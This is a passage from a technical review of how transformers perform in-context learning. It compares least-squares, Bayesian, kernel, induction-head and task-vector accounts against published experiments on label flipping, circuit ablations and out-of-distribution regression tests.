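The theory extends to priors that are not the same in every direction. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, allow any covariance for the training tasks and any other for the test tasks. Without noise, and with unlimited training prompts and tasks, their theory implies that the layer multiplies its raw estimate of each weight by

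c/(c + c̄d/n)

where c is the prior variance in that direction and c̄ is the average over all directions. If half the directions have variance 4 and half have variance 1, and n = 2d, the factors are 0.76 and 0.44. Even a single layer thus learns to trust the directions in which its training tasks varied most.

Letey and colleagues find that training on more distinct tasks lowers the error when the test tasks resemble the training tasks, but can raise it when the test tasks lie mainly in directions that were weak in training. The error rises because the layer has more accurately learned a prior that is wrong for the test tasks. They also find that it is sometimes better to train on a distribution other than the test distribution, and that their measure of the mismatch between training and test tasks predicts errors in nonlinear transformers as well.

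In *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) study the extreme case in which all training tasks lie in an r-dimensional subspace, like the multiples of (2, 1) in the table of priors. They show that the layer's prediction has three parts. The main part projects the average of yᵢxᵢ onto the subspace learned in training. The other two are noise terms; one depends on how typical the prompt is of the memorised tasks, and the other on how much of the prompt lies outside the subspace.

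Their formulas show that specialising lowers the layer's error on tasks from the subspace but raises it on arbitrary tasks. Suppose that d = 40, r = 10 and each test prompt has 160 noiseless demonstrations. After ample training on very long prompts, the specialised layer has an error of r/n, or about 0.06, on new tasks from the subspace and 0.81 on arbitrary tasks. A layer trained on unrestricted tasks has an error of 0.25 on both. The specialised layer can use the subspace fully only if it has trained on more than r distinct tasks, and the change at k = r is abrupt in the limit of long training prompts. Takanami and colleagues found similar trends in a one-layer softmax model, but no sharp transition.

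They also found that perfect training data made the layer worse. When they replaced the average of yᵢxᵢ with the exact w, the training data contained no information about directions outside the subspace, so the corresponding entries of Γ stayed near their random starting values. Finite prompts give estimates with small errors in every direction, and the layer learns to suppress the errors outside the subspace. This acts like a ridge penalty on Γ that weakens as prompts get longer.

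### Networks that miss the optimum

Many networks do not reach the posterior mean. Akyürek and colleagues found that their shallow networks missed it even on noiseless prompts, and they conclude that in-context learning "does not necessarily involve minimum-risk prediction". The network trained on sparse rules is a clearer case, because it had 12 layers and still had an error of 0.58 where the posterior mean has zero error.

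Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They use rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that treats behaviour as the best available response under limited computation. Single-layer linear attention fits this description well, since the proof by Mahankali and colleagues implies that the best such layer is the closest approximation to the Bayesian ridge solution that the architecture allows. On this view, training moves the network towards the posterior mean, and the architecture limits how close it can get.

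The reply works only if researchers specify those limits independently, since otherwise any shortfall could count as optimal under some constraint. Wurgaft and colleagues address this problem for finite pools by estimating complexity through compression and predicting results for training conditions outside the fit. Their model covers only prompts built from training tasks, and they leave unfamiliar prompts for future work. No comparable calculation explains why the sparse-rule network stops near the accuracy of Lasso.

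## The view that language models recognise tasks or compare examples instead of fitting a regression

A network that has learned dMMSE uses rules stored during training instead of fitting a new one, and many researchers think that pretrained language models handle everyday tasks in a similar way. A model trained on web text has already learned to translate French and to tell a good review from a bad one, so a few demonstrations may only need to show which task to perform. Others argue that models copy labels from matching demonstrations or average the labels of similar ones, which also doesn't require solving a least-squares problem.

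### Random and flipped labels

A least-squares fit depends on which output goes with which input. If the +1 and −1 labels in a sentiment task are replaced with coin flips, the fitted weights average zero over the flips, so the demonstrations no longer help with the query.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran this test on six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and normally 16 demonstrations per prompt. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points for most of the models they tested, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly from the text. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly supply the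 format, the kind of input and the set of possible labels, while the model can already match inputs to labels.

One of the six models, MetaICL, had received extra training on a large collection of tasks in the demonstration format. Random labels reduced its performance the least, by under one point. Training on demonstrations therefore doesn't always produce a model that learns from the pairing of inputs with labels. Unlike a transformer trained on regression, which has to use the pairing, a model trained on tasks with natural labels can often do without it.

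Later studies found that the result holds mainly for smaller models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels instead of randomising them, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the flipped rule should score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model followed the flipped labels on most but not all queries. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance.

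Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no connection to the task, so a model could succeed only by learning the pairing from the prompt. This reduced accuracy only a little in large models but a lot in small ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights were near chance, while the 540-billion-weight model scored well above it. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at learning "foo" and "bar" but worse at following flipped labels. With flipped labels, the tuned models never fell below chance, whereas the original ones went as low as 31% accuracy.

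Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities that models gave to each label as well as their accuracy. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. For LLaMA-2 70B on a set of film reviews, the average log probability of the right label dropped by 0.51, a cut of about 40% in its typical probability. They suggest several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels. Accuracy can stay the same while a model becomes much less confident, 16 demonstrations is a small number, and only one of the six models had more than 20 billion weights. On some tasks the models may also have been close to guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could not have made them much worse.

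Kossen and colleagues then built a task that could not have been in any model's training data. The model had to identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, and LLaMA-2 did significantly better than chance. It may have learned about authorship questions in general during training, but it can only have learned these two people's styles from the prompt. This result is hard to explain if demonstrations only identify a task the model already knows.

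Two other findings by Kossen and colleagues are just as hard to explain with least squares. When the labels contradicted what a model had learned in training, its performance levelled off before it had fully adopted the new rule, even with more demonstrations. Labels learned in training would not affect a least-squares fit to the demonstrations. Demonstrations near the query in the prompt also had more influence than distant ones. Least squares uses only the sums XᵀX and Xᵀy, which don't depend on the order of the demonstrations, so neither the minimum-norm fit nor ridge regression can produce this effect.

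### Task vectors and function vectors

If a model first works out the task and then applies it, it should have a representation of the task that works without the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) independently found vectors that behave like this, which they called task vectors and function vectors respectively.

The test uses patching, which means moving a vector from one prompt to another. For example, a researcher might run the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, dark →" and record the residual stream at the last arrow, in one of the middle layers. They would then run the prompt "big →" with the recorded vector inserted at its arrow. The second prompt has no examples to show that the task is to give an antonym, so if the model answers "small", the vector must have carried that information.

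Patching in a task vector works well on many simple tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-13B on translation, grammar, factual knowledge and other tasks. Without demonstrations, its average accuracy was 10%, which rose to 72% when a task vector was patched in. An ordinary prompt with four demonstrations gave 82%.

A function vector comes from selected attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe how to find these heads:

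1. Record each head's average output on intact prompts for a task.
2. Shuffle the outputs among the demonstrations, so that the prompts no longer show the task.
3. Insert one head's recorded average into the shuffled prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

The heads that raise it most are the function-vector heads, and the sum of their outputs is the function vector.

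In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that extracted vectors work much less well in late layers and are sensitive to where in the prompt the researcher inserts them. They instead trained a vector by gradient descent to make the right answers more likely on prompts without demonstrations. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors trained for early layers matched or beat ordinary in-context learning, so a single vector can evidently hold enough information for these tasks. However, the training used labelled examples, so its success doesn't show that a model builds an equally good vector when it reads a prompt.

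Another limit is that the function vector for a relation can depend on the prompt's format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors extracted for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. They also identified a different set of heads, whose outputs are similar whenever the relation is the same, and summed these outputs to get what they call concept vectors.

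To compare the two, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in "salty →". The model's most likely continuation was the French translation of "salty". They then added an antonym vector. The table shows the token whose probability rose most, in percentage points:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English prompts | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
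| Open-ended French prompts | "su", as in *sucré* (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice English prompts | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector encoded the language and layout of its source along with the relation. Concept vectors were more consistent but usually had a smaller effect when the formats matched, and the heads behind the two kinds of vector barely overlapped. This complicates the simplest recognition view, in which demonstrations call up an abstract task such as "give the antonym". The model does represent the task that abstractly, but the heads that contribute most to its answers represent something closer to "give the antonym in this format".

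### Copying with induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", the head raises the probability that "B" comes next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which adds information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "B" also contains information about "A". At the second "A", the induction head uses that information to find the position of "B" and copies the token there.

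Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. In small attention-only transformers, the heads appeared at the point in training when the models became sharply better at using context. Removing the heads undid much of that improvement.

Exact copying can't be the whole explanation, because the answer is often not in the prompt. For example, "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" doesn't contain "dog". Similarly, a head that only copies could not predict 1.2 from the demonstration (3, 4) → 10. In classification, though, the right label has usually appeared in an earlier demonstration, so copying could work if the model matched texts by meaning instead of by identical tokens.

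*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit of this kind in Llama 3 and Falcon models. The model first summarises each text at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". Attention heads then add that summary to the label's position. Finally, induction heads compare the query's summary with those stored at the labels and copy information from the labels whose summaries match best.

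Cho and colleagues tested the circuit by giving Llama 3 8B four demonstrations and cutting the attention links that each step needs. The model's accuracy was 68.6% with all links intact and 50.7% with no demonstrations.

| Links cut in every layer | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| From each demonstrated text to its summary | −30.6 |
| From each summary to its label | −3.4 |
| From the labels to the query's summary | −10.2 |

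Cutting similar numbers of randomly chosen links had a much smaller effect, so the circuit clearly contributes. But cutting the last set of links removed only part of the 17.9 points that the demonstrations add, so the circuit can't be the only route. Cho and colleagues attribute the rest to parallel routes. For example, the query's summary can take information from the summaries of earlier demonstrations without going through their labels.

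Induction heads can also do more than match single tokens. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5 models sequences of random tokens made from recurring chunks. For instance, if the chunks are "b c a" and "c b a", "c" is sometimes followed by "a" and sometimes by "b", and only the preceding tokens show which comes next. Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the right successor as the sequence went on. Switching off all the induction heads reduced the performance of the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance and severely damaged that of the model with 3 billion. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

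Induction heads should matter most in these sequences, which consist entirely of repetition. Yin and Steinhardt tested their role in ordinary few-shot tasks, using 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. But induction heads also tend to score fairly high as function-vector heads. When they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

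Part of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from how they measured in-context learning. They compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Induction heads affect this difference more than function-vector heads do in all but the smallest models, but function-vector heads affect few-shot accuracy more. Olsson and colleagues also found that removing most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning by their measure, because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context.

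Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads by mixing short strings of random tokens, each repeated once, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion weights. The models developed more induction activity but did not consistently improve on few-shot tasks. Among the largest models, the one trained only on natural text did best on simple word-function tasks. But removing the top 2% of induction heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads, especially in models trained only on natural text. Since the comparison was with random heads, some of that harm may come from the overlap that Yin and Steinhardt identified.

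Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started as induction heads and changed during training, while none changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that the copying done by induction heads helps a model learn the more capable function-vector mechanism, which later replaces it.

### Averaging the labels of similar examples

Kernel regression predicts a weighted average of the demonstrated outputs,

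ŷ = Σ yᵢK(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

where the kernel K measures how similar the query x is to each demonstrated input. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose that language models do this with their internal representations of the texts. The formula closely resembles softmax attention, with the labels as values and the similarities as attention scores. They prove that, under a simplified statistical model of text, the Bayesian prediction approaches a kernel regression as the number of demonstrations grows, apart from an error that depends on how unusual the task is.

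A small example shows how averaging differs from fitting. Take the demonstrations (1, 0, 0) → 2 and (0, 1, 0) → 4. The minimum-norm fit is (2, 4, 0). For the average, let the weights be the softmax of the dot products between the query and the two inputs:

| Query | Minimum-norm fit | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2.54 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 8 | 2.54 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | −2 | 3.46 |

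With positive weights that add up to one, the average always lies between 2 and 4. A different kernel could bring the first prediction closer to 2, but none with positive weights could reach 8, 0 or −2. A linear fit can predict values outside that range. When Garg and colleagues doubled the length of the query, their network's predictions stayed close to the straight line of the projected rule, which a plain average of the demonstrated outputs would not do. Researchers can use number-prediction tests to check language models in the same way.

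The two methods are more alike than they appear in the table. If the similarities were plain dot products and the weighted sum were not divided by the total similarity, the prediction for (2, 1, 0) would be 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8, the same as the fit. Linear attention computes this undivided sum. The kernel in Han and colleagues' theorem is also a kind of dot product, adjusted by an inverse covariance matrix, and can be negative. Their proof uses a version that divides by n instead of the total similarity. That version has the same form as one preconditioned gradient step from w = 0, so the kernel account and the simplest form of the iterative account are nearly the same there.

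Word labels make the methods even harder to tell apart. The model only has to give the right label the highest score, so it doesn't matter that an average of the labels can't fall outside their range.

Han and colleagues looked for signs of averaging in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They averaged the demonstrations' labels, weighted by each head's attention to each demonstration, and compared the result with the model's own answer. On film reviews, the average from the best head matched 89% of the model's answers. On other tasks the figure was mostly between 70% and 80%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the best head was chosen from 448 and guessing would often be right half the time on tasks with two labels. Even when a head's average matches the model's answer, that head may not have produced the answer.

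Han and colleagues acknowledge that their account explains neither the effect of demonstration order nor the robustness to random labels. Cho and colleagues' measurements suggest a way to account for the order effect. They found that a model's summaries of two texts are more alike when the texts are close together in the prompt, so a kernel that works on these summaries would give nearby demonstrations more weight. Cho and colleagues also argue that robustness to wrong labels counts against gradient descent, which is sensitive to them. The findings of Wei and colleagues and of Kossen and colleagues weaken that argument for large models.

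A simpler way to compare examples is a prototype rule, which averages the demonstrated inputs in each class and gives the query the label of the closest average. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, found that such a rule predicted the answers of eight language models, with 1 to 27 billion weights, better than five alternatives: an exemplar rule that compares the query with every demonstration, the single nearest neighbour, online gradient descent, a Bayesian estimate of the class averages and a Kalman filter.

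Xiong and colleagues avoided familiar categories by taking the labels from the model itself. They recorded its internal vector for each sentence, chose a direction in that space and labelled the sentence by which side its vector fell on. Models learned the labels well when the vectors varied a lot along the chosen direction. They made little progress on low-variance directions, even with hundreds of demonstrations. Some of the other rules classified the sentences more accurately than the language models did, using the same vectors, so the models were not making the best use of the information they had.

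In its standard form, a Kalman filter for fixed weights computes ridge regression one demonstration at a time. Its poorer match is therefore evidence that the models weren't doing a full regression on these vectors. The result says less about gradient descent. With labels of +1 and −1 and equally many demonstrations of each, the difference between the two class averages is

(2/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

which points in the same direction as one gradient step from w = 0 on all the demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues tested only the online version, which takes a step after each demonstration. The difficulty with low-variance directions is also what a few gradient steps or a ridge penalty would produce. Like a single gradient step, the prototype rule does not correct for overlap among the inputs.

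The prototype rule was the best match among six candidates, but it may not be a close one. All the tasks had two classes separated by a straight boundary, and Xiong and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other kinds of task.

### Task vectors as compressed regression

Supporters of the regression accounts can reply that a task vector may be a fitted rule, or a summary of the data used to fit one. Dong and colleagues develop this idea for linear attention. They train on problems of the form y = Wx, where y is a vector and W a matrix, and add an empty token between each x and y to stand for the arrow. For networks of a restricted form, they show that the training loss has critical points at which the first layer writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations at each arrow, and the later layers run GD++, the accelerated gradient method that von Oswald and colleagues proposed. When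 Dong and colleagues move one of these sums to a prompt without demonstrations, it acts like a single demonstration.

In the example with three coordinates, such a summary loses the difference between the first two weights. Adding the two demonstrations gives (1, 1, 0) → 6, whose minimum-norm fit is (3, 3, 0). That fit still predicts 6 for (1, 1, 0), but it predicts 3 for both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), whereas the fit to the full prompt predicts 2 and 4.

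When y is a vector, one gradient step on a single demonstration gives a rank-one matrix W, whose outputs all lie on one line. Such a matrix generally can't swap two vectors. If Wx = y and Wy = x, then x and y both lie on that line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives x = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. A task vector that works like one demonstration should therefore fail on tasks that run in both directions, such as changing "a" to "A" and "B" to "b", unless the two vectors in each pair are equal or opposite.

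Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Task | One way: full prompt | One way: task vector | Both ways: full prompt | Both ways: task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
| English to French | 83 | 84 | 54 | 35 |
| Present to past tense | 98 | 91 | 52 | 33 |
| Singular to plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |

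The vectors did much worse on tasks that required mapping in both directions, except for copying letters (98%) and antonyms (73%). Dong and colleagues treat these two as permitted cases, with equal vectors for copying and opposite vectors for antonyms.

This is a success for the regression account, which predicted a failure that earlier work on task vectors had missed. But the recognition view can explain much of the same pattern. "Give the antonym" is a single familiar task that works in both directions, while switching each word between English and French combines two tasks, and a vector for one would not help with the other. The full prompt also did badly on some two-way tasks, so the limits of a single vector can't be the only difficulty. Adding a separate vector at every arrow should help a good deal if those limits are the main difficulty, but when Dong and colleagues tried this on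 Llama-13B, accuracy on two-way tasks rose by only one to two points.

Their theory also gives task vectors a minor role. In the linear model, adding the arrow tokens does not improve the predictions. The vectors help only when training randomly deletes tokens, because they then serve as backup copies of the demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt's results point to a larger role in language models, where removing the function-vector heads greatly reduces accuracy even though the demonstrations remain in the prompt.

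## Whether the match survives outside the training distribution

Most of the accounts described so far, including least squares, a long run of gradient steps and a Bayesian estimate for Gaussian tasks, give nearly the same answers on ordinary test prompts. Any network with a low enough error must give those answers too. Unfamiliar prompts are a better test because least squares works for any inputs and any rule, whereas training doesn't directly constrain a network's answers to prompts it never included.

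How to interpret a failure outside the training distribution depends on whether training restricted the inputs x or the rules w. Suppose every training input is a multiple of (1, 0), while w can point in any direction. The test prompt contains the example (0, 2) → 6 and the query (0, 1). Least squares gives the weights (0, 3) and the answer 3. The Bayesian estimate for noiseless Gaussian tasks is the same, because it takes the inputs as given and needs a prior only for w.

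Given an example (x, y) and a query q, a single layer of linear attention outputs y(xᵀMq), where M is a learned 2 × 2 matrix. Only the top-left entry of M affects the outputs in training, because the second coordinate of every training input is 0. On the test prompt, the output is 12 times the bottom-right entry, which still has its random starting value. A layer that takes perfect gradient steps on inputs like those in training can therefore be useless on inputs whose second coordinate is not 0.

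If the inputs vary freely but every training rule is a multiple of (1, 0), the Bayesian estimate is always a multiple of (1, 0) too, so it predicts 0 for the query (0, 1) whatever the demonstrations are. The best single layer also predicts 0 because, by the formula of Letey and colleagues, it multiplies its raw estimate by 0 in any direction in which the training tasks don't vary.

| Method | Inputs in new directions | Rules in new directions |
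|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Works | Works |
| Bayesian estimate for the training tasks | Works | Fails |
| One gradient step with learned settings | Fails | Fails |

### Training on half of the input directions

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) ran both experiments in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network for 500,000 steps and used noiseless prompts with 40 demonstrations in 20 dimensions.

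In the main experiment, every training input, including the query, lay in one randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace, while w could point anywhere in the 20 dimensions. Hill and colleagues then tested the network on new prompts with inputs from the same subspace, from its orthogonal complement (the 10-dimensional space of vectors perpendicular to all the training inputs) and from the full space. The error of least squares reaches 0 after 10 demonstrations in either subspace and after 20 in the full space.

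The network did about as well as least squares on prompts from the training subspace while the problem was underdetermined. It did far worse on prompts from its complement and from the full space. Garg and colleagues' network had passed a subspace test, but they had trained it on all 20 dimensions.

Hill and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of input, and the error rose gradually as the unfamiliar part grew. To test whether the network ignores the unfamiliar part and does least squares on the rest, they projected the inputs onto the training subspace and ran least squares on the result. This method's errors differed clearly from the network's, so the network wasn't simply ignoring the new directions.

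Least squares and the Bayesian estimate would both have worked on the new inputs. The network's failure is therefore evidence against the stronger reading of the minimum-norm claim, that the layers carry out a procedure that produces the minimum-norm fit for any prompt. It is equally evidence against the claim that the network computes the Bayesian estimate in general. The network could still do one of these for inputs like those in training.

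The match is also likely to suffer for a mundane reason. The network multiplies each input by a matrix of learned weights. Under plain gradient descent, every update to that matrix is built from training inputs, so the part that acts on the complement would keep its random starting values. This holds only roughly here, because the experiment used AdamW, which rescales the update of each weight separately. Inputs from the complement would reach the later layers scrambled, even if those layers contained a perfect solver.

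The network was also less accurate than least squares on prompts from the training distribution. Once the demonstrations outnumbered the unknown weights, its error was several orders of magnitude higher, and training for up to three times as long made no appreciable difference. Hill and colleagues take this as clear evidence that transformers don't emulate least squares even in distribution. The result does rule out an exact solver, but the ridge regression in their comparison also had an error orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares. With noiseless data, only rounding limits the accuracy of least squares, so even a very good approximation can have a much larger error.

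### Training on half of the rules

In the second experiment, the inputs covered all 20 dimensions and the training rules came from a 10-dimensional subspace. The network again failed on rules from the complement of that subspace. The two experiments have different implications for the rival accounts, although Hill and colleagues describe the analysis and insights as identical.

A Bayesian learner should fail here because its estimate never leaves the training subspace. When the true rule is perpendicular to that subspace, the learner does worse than a method that always answers 0, because it treats the rule's outputs as noisy outputs of a familiar rule. With 40 demonstrations, the best fit within the training subspace has an expected error about 34% higher than answering 0. The failure is therefore evidence only against least squares.

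Other details of the experiment favour the Bayesian account. When Hill and colleagues set the dimension of the rule subspace to 5, 10 or 15, the network's error on familiar prompts levelled off after about as many demonstrations as the subspace had dimensions. A fit restricted to the subspace needs that many, whereas the minimum-norm fit needs 20. They also fitted a linear rule to the network's answers. The part of this rule inside the training subspace had an average length of 0.35, compared with 0.04 for the part outside.

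This is a problem even for the weakest reading of the claim, that the predictions match. A network trained on these rules departs from the minimum-norm fit when a familiar prompt contains few demonstrations. A network trained on noisy outputs also departed from that fit, behaving like ridge regression when tested on clean outputs.

### A signature of familiar prompts

Hill and colleagues looked inside the network for a sign that a prompt is unfamiliar. They recorded the residual stream at every input position just before the final readout, which gives 41 vectors per prompt, and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the vectors' length. On familiar prompts, two directions dominated, and they barely changed from one prompt to the next. On unfamiliar prompts, the length was spread over more directions, which varied between prompts. They call the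 pattern on familiar prompts a spectral signature.

The signature separates familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones well. Hill and colleagues measured how closely each prompt's two main directions agreed with a standard pair and marked out the region where 95% of familiar prompts should fall. For the network trained on half of the input directions, 94% of prompts from the training subspace fell inside the region, but only 19% of prompts from the complement did. For a network trained on the full space, both figures were above 90%. Prompts with a weaker signature also tended to have higher errors.

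The signature could be useful as an alarm, but it is weak evidence about the algorithm. The readout produces a prediction by taking the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector, so any accurate network is likely to concentrate its answer along a few fixed directions in the final vector, however it computed the answer. In the network trained on the full space, keeping only the two main directions changed the predictions by a mean squared difference of 0.09. The outputs have a variance of about 20, so the two directions contain nearly all of the answer. But the similar network of Garg and colleagues had an error of only about 0.012 on this scale, so the remaining accuracy depends on the other directions.

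### Collapse when the coefficients grow

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, studied an even simpler problem, polynomials of a single input. In the simplest case the rule is a line, a + bx. They drew the inputs and coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1 in training, then drew the coefficients from wider ranges in testing. The prompts contained up to 40 noiseless demonstrations, and the researchers counted errors only once there were enough to determine the rule, so least squares is exact at every range.

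The table gives mean squared errors for straight lines. The last row is a calculation, and the others are measurements.

| Method | ±1 (training range) | ±2 | ±3 | ±5 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
| Transformer without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 36.0 |
| Transformer with linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 3.47 | 29.7 |
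| Network without attention | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.9 |
| Transformer features with a ridge fit | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Kernel ridge regression (polynomial kernel) | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.002 |
| Bayesian estimate for the training range | 0 | 0.22 | 1.19 | 5.69 | 32.4 |

Some growth in error is natural because the outputs get larger. If a method's answers are proportional to the demonstrated outputs, coefficients 10 times as large give an error 100 times as large. Kernel ridge regression, which here amounts to ridge regression on powers of x, behaves this way. The transformer's error instead grows by a factor of three million. Even when divided by the average squared output, its error rises from 0.00002 to 0.02 when the range doubles, and to 0.65 at ±10. Always answering 0 would give a value of 1 on this measure. Polynomials of degree 2 to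 6 gave very similar curves.

Naim and colleagues argue that a standard regression algorithm wouldn't collapse like this. That is true of least squares, ridge regression, Newton's iteration and any number of gradient steps from w = 0, because their answers are all proportional to the demonstrated outputs. In a separate test that confirms the point, the researchers multiplied the outputs in a prompt by a common factor, and the network's answers grew by less than that factor.

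The Bayesian estimate for the training tasks, however, would collapse in much the same way. It never uses a coefficient outside the range from −1 to 1. If the true coefficient is 3 and the demonstrations make this plain, the estimate can come no closer than 1, which leaves a squared shortfall of 4. For coefficients drawn evenly between −σ and σ, the average squared shortfall is (σ − 1)³/3σ. The shortfall in the intercept counts in full, and the one in the slope counts for a third, which is the average of x². With plenty of demonstrations, the expected error is therefore about

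(4/9)(σ − 1)³/σ

This is the last row of the table. The transformer does somewhat better than the estimate at every wider range, but its error rises along a similar curve. The collapse is therefore good evidence against every procedure whose predictions are proportional to the outputs, including plain gradient descent, but poor evidence against the Bayesian account.

The result of a different test by Naim and colleagues is harder to reconcile with that account. They trained a network on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0. The network's accuracy fell sharply, even though the test inputs were no larger in magnitude than the training inputs. A Bayesian estimate would have remained accurate on the new inputs, because its prior is only over the coefficients.

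### Two proposed causes

Naim and colleagues trace the collapse to two parts of the transformer. One is the layer normalisation that most transformers apply just before the readout. In its basic form, it turns any vector with 256 coordinates into one whose length is at most √256 = 16. If the readout is a dot product with a vector of length 2, no answer can be larger than 32. Naim and colleagues prove that a transformer of this design always has some such bound. It therefore can't compute least squares for all inputs, however it was trained, because the right answer can be arbitrarily large. This rules out the most literal form of the claim, but the transformer could still compute least squares for inputs whose answers fall within the bound.

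However, the bound doesn't explain the collapse, because the table shows that a network trained without the final normalisation did just as badly. Dividing the outputs in each prompt by their typical size, then scaling the answer back up, reduced the error at very wide ranges but raised it to 0.10 in the training range.

The other proposed cause is that attention narrows to a few demonstrations. In a bare softmax layer, the scores grow with the query. If two demonstrations have scores of 1 and 0, the first gets about 2.7 times as much weight as the second. With a query nine times as large, the scores are 9 and 0, and the first gets about 8,100 times as much. To track this in trained networks, Naim and colleagues used the effective context size,

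1/(a₁² + a₂² + … )

where the a's are the attention fractions. It equals 40 when 40 positions share the attention equally and 1 when a single position takes it all. In the first layer it fell to about 1.8 when queries came from a range nine times as wide as in training.

The evidence that this narrowing causes the collapse is weak. The researchers measured it with large queries and ordinary demonstrations, while the errors in the table come from large coefficients and ordinary queries. Flattening the attention fractions didn't help, either after training or throughout it. Linear attention, which has no softmax to narrow, also collapsed. So did a network without attention, which averages a learned summary of each demonstration and combines the average with the query. The failure may have less to do with transformers than with how neural networks in general behave outside the range of their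 training data.

One design in the table, a hybrid, loses less accuracy outside the training range. A transformer computes 16 features from the inputs alone, and the ridge formula then fits the outputs to those features. The hybrid's predictions are proportional to the outputs by construction, so its error grows only about 100-fold. But the designers built in the regression step, so the transformer did not have to learn it, and within the training range the hybrid is nearly 80 times less accurate than the ordinary transformer.

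### How precise the answers are

A network that took one more optimiser step in every layer should keep improving with depth. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* tests this on noiseless problems with 20 demonstrations in 5 dimensions. At first, the error fell faster with each added layer than it does with each step of gradient descent. It then flattened at about 10⁻⁸, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent continues to about 10⁻¹⁴, the limit of the 32-bit arithmetic used in the study. The level of this plateau probably depends on the setup, since *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, an earlier version of this work, put it at 10⁻⁵.

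An error of 10⁻⁸ is negligible for most statistical purposes, so the plateau does not undermine the claim that the predictions match. But it is evidence against the idea that very deep networks take one step per layer, because the last 32 layers seem to contribute almost nothing.

The same study tested a 12-layer network on unfamiliar rules. The researchers gave every input matrix X a largest singular value of 5 and a smallest of 1, so a single step size suits all the problems. They then made the rule's weights 10 times as large. The error of a fixed number of gradient steps should grow 100-fold, but the network's error grew by a factor of about 10⁸. A badly tuned step size can't explain this, because the inputs determine the best step size and they had not changed.

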